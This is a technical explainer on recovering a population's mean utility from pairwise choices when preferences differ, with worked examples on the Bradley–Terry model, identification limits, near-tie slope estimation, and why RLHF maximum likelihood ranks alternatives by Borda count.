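# Estimating a population's mean utility from choices when people's preferences differ

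## The choice model, the mean utility, and what it means to recover its direction

Preference estimation means inferring how much people value things from the choices they make between them. Economists use it to study how people choose among cars or routes to work. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

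The data usually come from many people who each answer a few questions. For example, the January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). Three votes are too few to work out one person's preferences. The standard practice is to pool the votes and fit one utility function to all of them, as if a single person had cast them. Because voters differ in what they like, it is unclear whose utility the fitted function describes. Ideally, it would describe the population's mean utility. Checking whether it does requires a model of how one person answers a question, and then a model of how a population does.

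### From one person's answers to a population's

A person's utility for an alternative x is a number, u(x), that is higher the more they like x. The same person may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the model adds a random term to each utility and has the person pick the alternative with the larger total. This randomness is called response noise, and it is different from disagreement between people. If Anna answers a question one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, that is response noise. If Anna and Ben reliably favour opposite answers, their utilities differ. A pool with one answer from each person mixes response noise with disagreement.

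The usual choice is to let the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, independently for each alternative. The difference between two such terms has a convenient form, and the probability that the person picks x₁ over x₂ works out as

P(x₁ over x₂) = σ(u(x₁) − u(x₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, where σ is the logistic function. A utility gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Past that point the curve is nearly flat, because a probability cannot exceed 100% however strongly the person feels.

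Much of the theory also assumes that utilities are linear. Each alternative has a list of features φ(x), which for a car might be its price and range and for a piece of text might be the numbers in the last hidden layer of a language model. Each person has a utility vector β of weights on those features, and their utility is the weighted sum φ(x)·β. Only the feature difference X = φ(x₁) − φ(x₂) matters for a choice, so the person picks the first alternative with probability σ(X·β). *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) works in this setting and notes that assuming linearity rules nothing out if the features can be as general as one likes.

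In a population, β varies from person to person. Write β̄ for its average, the mean utility vector, and ε = β − β̄ for a person's taste deviation. Pick a person at random, show them a pair with feature difference X, and the probability that they favour the first alternative is

E[σ(X·β)],

where the average E runs over people. This is the choice probability, and it is all that a pool of anonymous single answers can reveal about that pair, however large the pool. The quantity one wants is the gap in mean utility, E[X·β] = X·β̄. The choice probability averages after the logistic curve has squashed each person's utility gap. The mean utility averages before.

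For example, suppose people choose between an option and a default that everyone values at zero. Seventy percent of them mildly like the option and give it utility 1, while the other thirty percent strongly dislike it and give it −4. The option's mean utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so the default is better on average. But the first group picks the option 73.1% of the time and the second picks it 1.8% of the time, so the choice probability is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517, and most answers favour the option that is worse on average. Aouad and colleagues, who use a population of this kind, observe that the harm from choosing the more popular option has no upper limit. If the thirty percent value the option at −100, its mean utility drops to −29.3, but the choice probability only falls to 0.512 because they were already rejecting it nearly every time.

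### Errors that more data cures and errors that it does not

It is easy to run together several things that can go wrong here, and the same example separates them.

Sampling error comes from having finitely many answers, and it shrinks toward zero as the number of answers grows. With 1,000 answers, the observed share in favour of the option is typically within about 1.6 percentage points of the true 51.7%, so a survey of that size could easily show a majority on either side. With a million answers, the typical error is 0.05 points.

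Asymptotic bias is the error that remains even with unlimited data. Logistic maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a reward model, picks the utility function that makes the observed answers most probable. With a single pair, this is the utility gap that reproduces the observed share, here log(0.517 / 0.483), or about 0.07. The estimate settles on 0.07 as answers accumulate. The true mean is −0.5, so the estimate has the wrong sign, and collecting more data makes the analyst more confident in it.

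Failure of identification is worse, because changing the estimator cannot fix it. A second population in which everybody gives the option a utility of 0.07 would also pick it 51.7% of the time. An analyst who knew the choice probability exactly could not tell the two populations apart, yet the option's mean utility is negative in the first and positive in the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states the general fact that populations with different mean utilities can produce identical choice probabilities unless the curve from utility gaps to probabilities is a straight line.

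Asymptotic bias is a property of a particular estimator, whereas identification depends on the data and the assumptions made about the population. Even if assumptions about how tastes vary make the mean recoverable in principle, maximum likelihood may still converge to a different value.

### Why the direction of the mean is enough

Choices do not determine the absolute scale of utility, even in a population of identical people. If everyone's utilities and the response noise both double, every choice probability stays the same. The logistic model fixes the noise at a standard size and measures utility relative to it. It therefore makes sense to estimate only the direction of β̄, which is the vector rescaled to length one, β̄/‖β̄‖.

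An estimator is consistent in direction if its estimate from n answers, also rescaled to length one, converges to β̄/‖β̄‖ as n grows. This requires β̄ to be non-zero, because there is no direction to find if tastes cancel out exactly. The angular error is the angle between the estimated and true vectors. An error of 0° is perfect, 90° means the estimate has no component along the truth, and 180° means it points the opposite way. The two vectors give opposite orderings of a pair when its feature difference X falls in the wedge between the planes perpendicular to them. If feature differences pointed equally in all directions, the share of pairs in the wrong order would be the angle divided by 180°, so an error of 36° would misorder one pair in five. Real feature differences may bunch in some directions, which can make the share higher or lower.

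For training a language model, losing the length of β̄ does little harm. The developer usually looks for a policy π, a probability distribution over answers, that maximises

E[u(x)] − γ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over the answers x that the policy produces. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model π_ref, the model before this stage of training, and the temperature γ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The closed-form solution makes π(x) proportional to π_ref(x) · exp(u(x)/γ), so utility enters only through the ratio u(x)/γ. Tripling both the utilities and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged. Aouad and colleagues show that a reward with the right direction but the wrong length therefore gives the same family of policies as β̄, with different temperatures. The wrong length doesn't matter if a developer chooses γ by looking at how the resulting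 model behaves. It can matter if γ is fixed in advance, because a reward that is too long moves the policy too far from π_ref. Halpern and colleagues warn that under such strong optimization, even a small gap in reward between two answers can shift a lot of probability.

For general utilities, ranking the alternatives correctly is weaker than recovering the direction of the mean utility. Suppose the reference model produces three answers equally often, and their mean utilities are 0, 1 and 2. A reward function that scores them 0, 1 and 10 ranks them correctly. Under the true utilities, the odds of the best answer against the middle one equal the odds of the middle one against the worst. Under these scores, the logarithm of the first odds is nine times the logarithm of the second. Both relationships hold at every positive temperature, so no positive γ turns one policy into the other. At zero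 temperature, where the model always gives its top answer, both rewards lead to the same policy. Aouad and colleagues also note that if the reference model already favours the answers in the same order, the tuned policies keep that order.

If utilities are linear and the alternatives are varied enough, the correct ranking of the alternatives by mean utility determines the direction of β̄. The order of each pair determines which side of the plane perpendicular to β̄ its feature difference lies on. With a dense enough set of pairs, only one plane, and therefore only one direction, is consistent with all the orderings. With only a few alternatives, many directions can be consistent with the same ranking.

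### Why the mean is the target

All of this assumes that mean utility is worth recovering. The classic argument for that is a theorem about how a society should rank lotteries (gambles over outcomes), which the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences satisfy them too and treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank lotteries by the sum of individual utilities, which for a fixed population is the same as ranking them by the mean.

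Harsanyi's theorem fits RLHF imperfectly because it applies to utilities that govern choices between gambles. Annotators compare one definite text with another, and the logistic model infers their utilities from how consistently they choose. These two utility scales may not agree. One could be a nonlinear function of the other, and then averaging them would give different answers. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities concern sure outcomes. The theorem is a good reason to take the mean seriously, but it does not prove that the mean of the utilities inferred by the logistic model is what matters.

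A second argument is based on the choice data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide a population into types, each with its own reward function, and ask which ways of combining the types' rewards give a well-defined objective. They start from the fact that choices depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to every reward of one type, for example, doesn't change that type's choice probabilities. Since no amount of data can determine such added constants, a sensible rule for combining rewards should rank alternatives in the same order whatever the constants are.

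Maximising the reward of the worst-off type fails this test. Suppose type A gives two answers the rewards 1 and 0, and type B gives them 2 and 4. The lowest reward is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second, so the first answer wins. Adding 10 to both of A's rewards changes nobody's choices, but the lowest rewards become 2 and 4, so the second answer wins. The mean reward is 0.5 higher for the second answer both before and after the change.

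Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak regularity conditions, the only rules that pass are affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. The proof requires the difference in combined reward, f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c), to depend only on r₂ − r₁ for any list of constants c. Setting c = −r₁ then means that some function ψ must satisfy ψ(r + Δ) = ψ(r) + ψ(Δ), and the only continuous or monotone functions that do so are linear. Strictly, any increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, also passes a test of ordering alone, but it produces the same ranking as the sum.

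The result does not determine the weights. Equal weights come from the further judgement that people should count equally. The result also covers only rules that score an alternative from people's rewards for that alternative alone. This excludes Borda count, which scores an alternative by how often people prefer it to the others in the data. The worst-off rule becomes well defined again if one assumes values for the constants, for instance by setting everyone's utility from some shared default to zero.

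### Comparing one person's utility with another's

An average of utilities means something only if a unit of Anna's utility is comparable to a unit of Ben's. Economists have long been suspicious of such comparisons, but ruling them out limits how preferences can be combined. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting procedure meets a short list of efficiency and fairness conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites work by d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) that traces this impossibility to the assumption that utilities carry only rank order and cannot be compared between people. Allowing some comparison makes a utilitarian criterion such as the mean possible.

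In the logistic model, the common unit of utility comes from response noise. The model gives everyone the same amount of noise, so a utility gap of 1 means that any person picks the better alternative 73% of the time. If person i instead has a personal noise level sᵢ, their choice probability is σ(X·β/sᵢ), and we could estimate only the ratio β/sᵢ even with unlimited answers from them. If Anna and Ben have equally strong and opposite preferences about a pair, with gaps of +2 and −2, the mean is zero. But if Ben is in a hurry and answers with twice the noise, his answers look like those of someone with a gap of −1. His preference then gets half the weight of Anna's, and the apparent mean is +0.5, in Anna's favour.

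Echenique and colleagues face the same issue in a model where people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then choose. Assuming a common threshold in this model plays the same role as assuming equal noise. If thresholds vary arbitrarily and each person answers once, the individual thresholds cannot be recovered, and they show that their estimate of the supposedly common threshold converges to the lowest one in the population. Where thresholds differ with something observable, such as the type of task or the annotation interface, Echenique and colleagues suggest fitting a separate threshold for each group. This helps with the statistics, but someone may be perfectly consistent about punctuation and torn about a medical decision, so equally consistent answers need not reflect equal stakes, and choice data alone cannot settle whether they do.

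Others accept comparisons between people but reject the mean because it ignores how utility is spread. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, so their means are equal. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first answer (4 against 3 if there are two people). Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead aim to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far a person falls short of what would have been best for them. Regret is a difference between two of the same person's utilities, so the unknown constants cancel. Unlike the plain worst-off rule, this objective therefore doesn't depend on those constants, but it still needs a common unit.

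Voting-based objectives don't need a choice model. A maximal lottery, for example, is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats, on average, in head-to-head votes, and computing it requires only the choice probabilities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) builds policies from voting axioms and adds its own requirement, population-proportional alignment, which ties a group's influence to its share of the population.

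Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the choice between mean utility and a vote changes which response wins. Nine in ten people slightly prefer the second of two responses, valuing it at 1 and the first at 0.5. The remaining tenth find the second offensive and value it at −10, and they also value the first at 0.5. The first response has the higher mean utility, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second wins a vote with 56% of answers. Shirali and colleagues consider the vote's result a defect and call it a tyranny of the majority, though they also say that the choice of aggregation is as much a social and policy question as a technical one. Anyone who doubts that the offended tenth's −10 is on the same scale as everyone else's 0.5 has a reason to prefer the vote.

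## When choice data determine the mean utility at all

Whether choice probabilities determine the mean utility depends on which pairs people compare and on what links one pair to another. A single pair is never enough. Pairs that differ only slightly in the same features are enough in principle, even if preferences are distributed asymmetrically, but they are hard to use in practice.

### One pair of alternatives

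Suppose one answer to a question is a thousand words longer than another. Seventy percent of people gain 1 unit of utility from the extra length and the other thirty percent lose 3. The mean utility of the extra length is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the shorter answer is better on average. The choice probability for the longer answer is

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−3) = 0.512 + 0.014 = 0.526.

As in the earlier example, a population whose members all agree can produce the same share. If everybody gains 0.104 from the extra length, the choice probability is σ(0.104), which is also 0.526. An estimator that uses only single anonymous choices will therefore rank the shorter answer higher equally often in both populations. If it does so 95% of the time, it is right 95% of the time in the first population and wrong 95% of the time in the second. No such estimator can guarantee being right more than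 half the time in both.

An estimate of the mean can be wrong in size as well as sign. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with just two annotators and two alternatives, any algorithm can miss the mean utilities by an arbitrarily large amount, even if its data match the choice probabilities exactly. Suppose the annotators pick the first alternative two thirds of the time on average. If both pick it at that rate, each has a utility gap of 0.69. But if one picks it 99.99% of the time and the other 33.34%, the average is still two thirds, and the gaps are 9.21 and −0.69, which have a mean of 4.26. As the first annotator's probability approaches 100%, the mean gap grows without limit, while the second annotator's gap barely changes.

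With two equally weighted annotators, the majority of answers at least favours the right alternative, because two people's utilities are always symmetric around their mean. This is a simple case of joint symmetry. The 70/30 population lacks this symmetry.

This happens because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. A utility gap of 1 moves a person's choice probability 23.1 points from 50%, and a gap of −3 moves it 45.3 points the other way. The second group's preference is three times as strong, but its choice probability moves less than twice as far. Weighted by group size, the shifts are 16.2 points toward the longer answer and 13.6 points toward the shorter one.

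Under a linear choice rule, choice data would determine the mean utility gap. If people picked the longer answer with probability 1/2 + gap/8, for gaps between −4 and 4, the 70/30 population would pick it 47.5% of the time. Subtracting a half and multiplying by 8 gives −0.2, the mean gap. This works for any population within those limits, because under a linear rule the average choice probability depends only on the average gap. A linear rule needs such limits because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1.

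Shirali and colleagues show how the curvature enters by expanding the choice probability around the mean gap m. If V is the variance of people's gaps, the choice probability is approximately

σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V.

Here σ(−0.2) is 0.450, and the variance of 3.36 adds about 0.041, giving 0.492, which is still on the correct side of one half. The rest of the rise to 0.526 comes from higher-order terms, the first of which measures how lopsided the disagreement is.

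### The impossibility result for anonymous answers

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the ranking of the alternatives by mean utility if nothing links the alternatives to each other and the data contain no information about who gave which answer. This holds for any number of alternatives from two up, so adding alternatives doesn't help. The result also assumes that there are at least two types of people and that choice probabilities vary continuously with utility gaps.

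The standard for learning here is low. An algorithm only has to find the correct ranking of k alternatives with a probability that exceeds that of a random guess, 1/k!, by some fixed margin ε. It can ask for any number of answers, as long as that number depends only on ε and the mean utilities, and not on how widely individual utilities vary around them.

The paper's simplest proof starts with any population and a large number γ. In a new population, a share 1/γ of people keep their original tastes but have their utilities multiplied by γ, and everybody else is indifferent between all the alternatives. The new mean is (1/γ) · γ · ū + (1 − 1/γ) · 0 = ū, the same as before, so the algorithm has to return the same ranking from the same number of answers, n.

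But the chance that n answers include any from somebody who cares is at most n/γ. As γ grows, the data become indistinguishable from coin tosses, and the algorithm must produce the correct ranking from coin tosses with probability at least 1/k! + ε. The same argument applies to each of the k! rankings, with n large enough for all of them. The algorithm returns only one ranking at a time, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. But they would sum to at least 1 + k! · ε, so ε must be zero.

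If everybody has a utility gap of 0.2, the choice probability is 55%, and about 400 answers put the observed share two standard errors from a half. If one person in a thousand has a gap of 200 and the rest are indifferent, the mean is still 0.2, but the choice probability is 50.05% and it takes about four million answers to put the share two standard errors from a half.

The proof shows that no single sample size works for every population with a given mean, but it does not show a failure of identification. In the diluted population, the choice probability of 50.05% is still on the correct side of one half, so an analyst who knew it exactly would get the ranking right.

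A separate proof in the same paper, modelled on the work of Procaccia and colleagues, does show that choice probabilities can fail to identify the mean utility. It constructs populations where every choice probability is exactly 50% but the means differ. In a simplified version with two alternatives, half the population tends to prefer A and half tends to prefer B, and each group picks its preferred alternative two thirds of the time. Everyone in the B group has a utility gap of 0.69 in favour of B. The A group splits like the two annotators above, so its mean gap is 4.26 in favour of A. The whole population picks A exactly half the time, yet the mean favours A by (4.26 − 0.69)/2 = 1.78. Swapping the labels gives a population with the same choice probabilities whose mean favours B.

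Shirali and colleagues also connect the result to Arrow's theorem. If an algorithm compares each pair among three alternatives separately, its ranking of A against B cannot depend on C. A robust version of Arrow's theorem implies that such an algorithm can almost always give a consistent ordering only if it almost always follows one voter. Ranking by mean utility doesn't follow one voter, which again gives a lower bound on the algorithm's error rate.

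A linear rule can solve the problem even though the result covers every continuous curve, because the result depends on letting utilities grow large. The proof multiplies them by γ without limit, and any curve that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually flatten. The result wouldn't apply if an analyst knew that all utility gaps fell on a straight stretch of the curve. Bounding the utilities under a logistic curve doesn't help in the same way, because the 70/30 example needs no gap larger than 3. It does allow distortion bounds, which guarantee that a policy achieves some fraction of the best possible mean utility.

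### Small differences reveal the mean

Aouad and colleagues are right that recovering the mean utility is impossible in general. They are also right that choice data identify its direction under fairly weak assumptions, a claim for which they cite econometric work.

Suppose that utility is linear in length, so a hundred extra words have a tenth of the effect of a thousand. In the 70/30 population, seventy percent of people now gain 0.1 and thirty percent lose 0.3. The choice probability for the longer answer is

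0.7 · σ(0.1) + 0.3 · σ(−0.3) = 0.495,

so most answers now favour the shorter text, which is the better one on average. In the other population, where a thousand words were worth 0.104 to everybody, a hundred words are worth 0.0104 and the choice probability is 0.503. The two populations that looked identical at a thousand words are different at a hundred.

This works because any smooth curve is nearly straight if one looks at a short enough piece of it. Near zero, the logistic function is

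σ(t) = 1/2 + t/4 − t³/48 + …

Replacing t by a person's utility gap X·β and averaging over people gives

E[σ(X·β)] = 1/2 + X·β̄/4 − E[(X·β)³]/48 + …

When X is small, the cubic term is much smaller than the linear one, and the linear term depends on people's tastes only through their mean. Gaps of −0.3 and 0.1 produce shifts of 7.4 and 2.5 points away from 50%, a ratio very close to the true three to one.

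The mean utility vector is therefore four times the slope of the choice probability at X = 0, and varying one feature at a time gives its components one by one. The distribution of taste deviations can have any shape, and the cubic term need not be finite. For a fixed direction v and a small step s, the ratio (σ(s v·β) − 1/2)/s is at most |v·β|/4 in absolute value, so we can take the limit inside the average whenever the mean of β exists.

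The next table applies this to the 70/30 population. The third column gives the utility of a thousand words as estimated from the choice probability for a smaller difference, treating the curve as a straight line. The true value is −0.2. The last column shows how many answers are needed for the expected share to be two standard errors from a half.

| Extra words | Choice probability for the longer answer | Estimated mean utility of 1,000 words | Answers needed |
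|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4995 | −0.200 | 4,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.4952 | −0.194 | 43,000 |
| 500 | 0.4904 | −0.076 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5260 | +0.104 | 1,500 |

The majority changes sides at about 693 words. Beyond that point, an analyst with enough answers reaches the wrong conclusion. At a thousand words, the analyst needs fewer answers to reach the wrong conclusion than to reach the right one at any of the smaller differences in the table.

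An analyst can recover the direction of β̄ even if the curve isn't logistic. Suppose everybody's response noise follows some other distribution, and the resulting curve F has a finite, positive slope F′(0) at zero. The slopes of the choice probability are then F′(0) · β̄, so an analyst who doesn't know F′(0) can still recover the direction of β̄, but not its length.

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, study the mixed logit, which is economists' name for the logistic model with utility vectors that vary across people. They prove that its choice probabilities identify the whole distribution of β, without assuming that the distribution belongs to a particular family such as the normal. They need features to vary only locally, whereas related papers had relied on a "special regressor", a feature that ranges over very large values. One of their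 two arguments is constructive, meaning that it shows how to compute the distribution from the choice probabilities.

Local variation might reveal the whole distribution of β because the derivatives of the choice probability depend on its moments. The first derivative depends on the average of β, the second can depend on averages of its squares and products, the third on averages of its cubes, and so on. If those averages exist and grow slowly enough, they determine the distribution. Otherwise they may not, since a log-normal distribution, for example, shares all its moments with other distributions.

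Pairwise choices reveal less than this. The logistic curve has the same shape on either side of zero, so its second derivative there is zero and the averages of squares drop out. Suppose half of a population has utility vector b and the other half has −b. Together they pick the first alternative 50% of the time for every possible pair, as would a population in which everyone is indifferent, so no set of pairwise choices can distinguish the two populations. But the mean utility is zero in both, so this ambiguity doesn't affect an estimate of the mean.

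The theorem of Fox and colleagues concerns the multinomial model, in which people choose among several alternatives. A third alternative is enough to distinguish these two populations. If two of the three have utility zero for everybody, indifferent people pick the remaining one a third of the time, while a population split evenly between people who love it and people who hate it picks it about half the time.

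The slope argument makes three assumptions. First, people's tastes must be independent of the pairs they see. On a chatbot website, people who ask for essays probably see more pairs of long answers than people who ask for quick facts, so the choice probabilities for long and short answers may describe different groups of people. Second, the features must be able to take small values. Length can do this, but refusal can't, because an answer either refuses a request or doesn't. Third, everyone's responses must follow the same noise curve.

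### Why both results hold

The impossibility result assumes a finite list of alternatives, to which each person can assign any utilities. A person's utility for a thousand extra words then implies nothing about their utility for a hundred. In the proof, we can therefore choose utilities for each alternative separately, and no comparison has to be close to a tie. The slope argument instead assumes a continuum of alternatives, and the same few weights determine a person's utility for all of them.

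Shared features aren't enough to determine the mean utility without small feature differences. Suppose the data contain only a fixed, finite set of feature differences, none of them zero. A tiny group with enormous utility vectors can then change the mean greatly while hardly changing any choice probability, and slight adjustments to everyone else's tastes can offset those small changes. Pairs with arbitrarily small feature differences prevent this, because for some of them even the enormous utility vectors give utility differences small enough to fall on the straight part of the choice probability curve.

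Utilities need not be linear, as long as each person's utility changes smoothly as an answer changes. Choices between an answer and a slightly edited version show how fast mean utility is changing at that point, so one can go from any answer to any other in small steps and add up the changes. In the 70/30 population, a change of a thousand words can be split into ten steps of a hundred words. Each step has a choice probability of 0.4952, and treating each as linear gives a total of −0.194. Smaller steps would bring the total closer to −0.2. Linear utilities are convenient because the change is the same at every point, so a single set of small comparisons is enough.

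Procaccia and colleagues also note that their impossibility theorem doesn't contradict earlier positive results for mixtures of logistic models, because those results require enough alternatives to make the problem identifiable.

The two sides also define success differently. Identification assumes that the analyst knows every choice probability exactly. Learning, as Shirali and colleagues define it, requires a sample size that doesn't depend on how much people disagree. The dilution proof works for linear utilities too. If one person in γ has the utility vector γ·β̄ and everyone else's is zero, the slope at zero is still β̄/4. But the choice probability is close to a straight line only while X·β̄ is well below 1/γ, so the analyst needs pairs closer and closer to a tie as γ grows. Even with linear utilities and a continuum of pairs, no number of answers suffices for all populations with the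 same mean.

### From identification to an estimate

If we could limit how strongly people feel, the slope argument would lead to a simple estimator. It would discard every pair whose feature difference is longer than some cut-off h and fit a straight line to the remaining answers. But few pairs remain when there are many features. If the feature differences have standard normal components and h is 0.5, 38% of pairs remain with one feature, 12% with two, and only about one in four million with ten. The last hidden layer of a language model has thousands of features.

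The remaining answers also contain little information, because near a tie everybody's choice is close to a coin toss. A smaller h makes the line a better approximation but leaves fewer answers, each with a weaker signal. Under standard smoothness conditions, the best choice of h gives an error that shrinks like n^(−2/(d+6)), where n is the number of answers and d is the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many answers for an ordinary average, but here it takes 11 times as many with one feature and 256 times as many with ten. For a similarly general setting, Aouad and colleagues put the best rate among estimators at n^(−1/d), so halving the error with ten features would take about a thousand times as many answers.

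Estimating the whole distribution of tastes is no easier. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, assume that a person picks the first alternative whenever X·β is positive. X includes a constant whose weight absorbs any random shock, so the model needs no separate noise term. Doubling someone's β never changes their choice, so Gautier and Kitamura rescale every β to length one. Each person is then a point on a sphere, and the probability that the first alternative is chosen is the share of people in the half of the sphere centered on the direction of X. The task is to recover the density of people at each point from the shares in all these halves.

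As in the logistic model, we cannot detect balanced disagreement from pairwise choices. These choices determine only the odd part of the density, which is half the difference between the density at a point and the density at the opposite point. To recover the rest, Gautier and Kitamura assume that everyone's preferences lie in the same half of the sphere, as they would if everyone preferred lower prices. They also need the features other than the constant to range over all possible values, which excludes discrete and bounded features.

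Even then, the inversion is ill-posed. Two very different densities can produce nearly identical choice probabilities, so small sampling errors can become large errors in the estimate. Gautier and Kitamura control this by smoothing. Under favourable conditions, the error shrinks at the rate N^(−s/(2s+2d−1)), where N is the number of answers, d is the number of coefficients including the constant, and s measures how smooth the density is. With s = 2, halving the error takes about 11 times as many answers for two coefficients and about 2,900 times as many for ten. The error shrinks more slowly when extreme feature values are rarer.

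Their estimator has an explicit formula, whereas an earlier maximum likelihood method required a difficult numerical search. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) returns to maximum likelihood and compares it with the explicit formula in simulations that estimate the distribution of only two coefficients.

Whatever the sample size, the slope argument also depends on the choice model being accurate near ties, where it is hardest to check. If people treat two answers as equal whenever their lengths differ by less than fifty words, they choose between such answers at random, and the slope at zero is zero however much they care about larger differences. A researcher could get more data near ties by writing pairs of nearly identical answers, but annotators are least likely to take those comparisons seriously.

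### Why response noise is necessary

The slope argument requires that people sometimes pick the answer they like less. Suppose instead that everyone in the 70/30 population always picks the answer they prefer. Then 70% of them pick the longer answer, whether it is longer by a thousand words, a hundred, or one. If the other 30% lost 30 units of utility instead of 3, the share would still be 70%. Making the difference in length smaller doesn't show how strongly anyone feels, because each person's choice depends only on the sign of their utility gap.

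The logistic function has become a step with no finite slope at zero, so the expansion no longer works. Rescaling every vector to length one, as Gautier and Kitamura do, doesn't restore the missing intensities. In this example, it replaces 1 and −3 with 1 and −1, so the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which has the wrong sign. If people answer without noise, information on intensity has to come from another source, such as response times.

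More noise can therefore make choices a better guide to the mean. If everyone in the 70/30 population answered the thousand-word question with ten times the usual noise, their choice probabilities would be the same as for a difference of a hundred words at the usual noise. The share choosing the longer answer would drop from 52.6% to 49.5%, so the majority would choose the shorter answer, which has the higher mean utility. But the margin would be only half a percentage point, which takes tens of thousands of answers to detect.

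Unequal noise remains a problem even near ties, because the slope at zero measures the average of βᵢ/sᵢ, where sᵢ is person i's noise level. If the 30 percent of the 70/30 population who dislike long answers respond with twice as much noise as the others, the mean estimated from the slope is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = +0.25 in favour of the longer answer, even with unlimited data arbitrarily close to a tie.

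## What maximum likelihood learns when every alternative has its own reward

Logistic maximum likelihood uses all the pairs, without treating near-ties specially. Its limit is easiest to work out when the alternatives share no features, so each can have any reward. The fitted rewards then rank the alternatives by Borda count, which is an alternative's average probability of being preferred to an alternative drawn from the comparison data. This ranking can differ from the ranking by mean utility.

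### Fitted wins equal observed wins

Write r(a) for the fitted reward of alternative a, p(a,c) for the choice probability of a over c, and w(a,c) for the share of the data that compares a with c. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the rewards that maximise

Σ w(a,c) · [p(a,c) · log σ(r(a) − r(c)) + (1 − p(a,c)) · log σ(r(c) − r(a))],

where the sum runs over all pairs. A small increase in r(a) changes the term for the pair a and c at the rate w(a,c) · [p(a,c) − σ(r(a) − r(c))]. At the maximum these changes cancel, so for every alternative a,

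Σ_c w(a,c) · σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c w(a,c) · p(a,c).

The right side is the number of comparisons that a wins in the data, and the left side is the number that the fitted model predicts. The fit therefore matches each alternative's total number of wins exactly. It usually can't match the results for every pair, because with ten alternatives there are 45 choice probabilities but only nine free differences in reward.

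Now suppose the analyst forms each pair by drawing two alternatives independently from a distribution μ. The pair a and c then appears in proportion to μ(a) · μ(c), and the factor μ(a) cancels from a's equation. Adding μ(a)/2 to both sides, as if a also met itself and won half the time, gives

Σ_c μ(c) · σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c μ(c) · p(a,c),

with both sums now running over all the alternatives. The right side is the Borda count of a. The left side is G(r(a)), where G(t) = Σ_c μ(c) · σ(t − r(c)). G is the same function for every alternative and it is increasing, so an alternative has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

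Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this equivalence for RLHF, building on earlier work that connected Borda count with preference learning. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity and response noise, so the proof needs no particular model of how people choose. Many developers add a penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) · Σ r(a)², which doesn't change the ranking because it only adds another increasing term to the left side.

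Their proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear in the data. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to independent draws from any μ, as in the derivation above. They state it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without fitting a separate reward model.

It matters that the two alternatives in each comparison are drawn independently. Suppose everybody has the same utilities, 3 for a, 2 for b and 0 for c, and that 10% of comparisons are between a and b and 90% between b and c. Then a wins 73% of its comparisons and b wins 82%, mostly because b is usually compared with c, which has the lowest utility. Maximum likelihood still recovers the utilities and ranks a first, because the model is correct. So when some pairs are compared more often than independent draws would produce, the fitted ranking can differ from the ranking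 by share of comparisons won, and when people disagree it has no equally simple description.

### When the Borda and mean-utility rankings agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the fitted rewards rank alternatives by mean utility. Let ū(a) be the mean utility of a, and let ε(a) be the amount by which a randomly chosen person's utility for a exceeds ū(a). Their theorem requires the deviations ε(a) to be independent and identically distributed across alternatives. It also requires the difference ε(b) − ε(a) to be below zero with probability exactly one half, and below any positive number with probability greater than one half. Normal and uniform deviations meet this second requirement.

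The proof is short. A person picks a over b when ū(a) + ε(a) is larger than ū(b) + ε(b), which means that ε(b) − ε(a) is smaller than ū(a) − ū(b). The choice probability is therefore

p(a,b) = F(ū(a) − ū(b)),

where F(t) is the probability that the difference between two independent deviations is below t. Since every alternative has the same distribution of deviations, the same F applies to every pair, and the Borda count of a is Σ_c μ(c) · F(ū(a) − ū(c)). If ū(a) is larger than ū(b), each term in this sum is at least as large as the matching term for b. For the opponent c = b it is strictly larger, because F(ū(a) − ū(b)) exceeds one half while b scores exactly one half against itself. So a has the higher Borda count.

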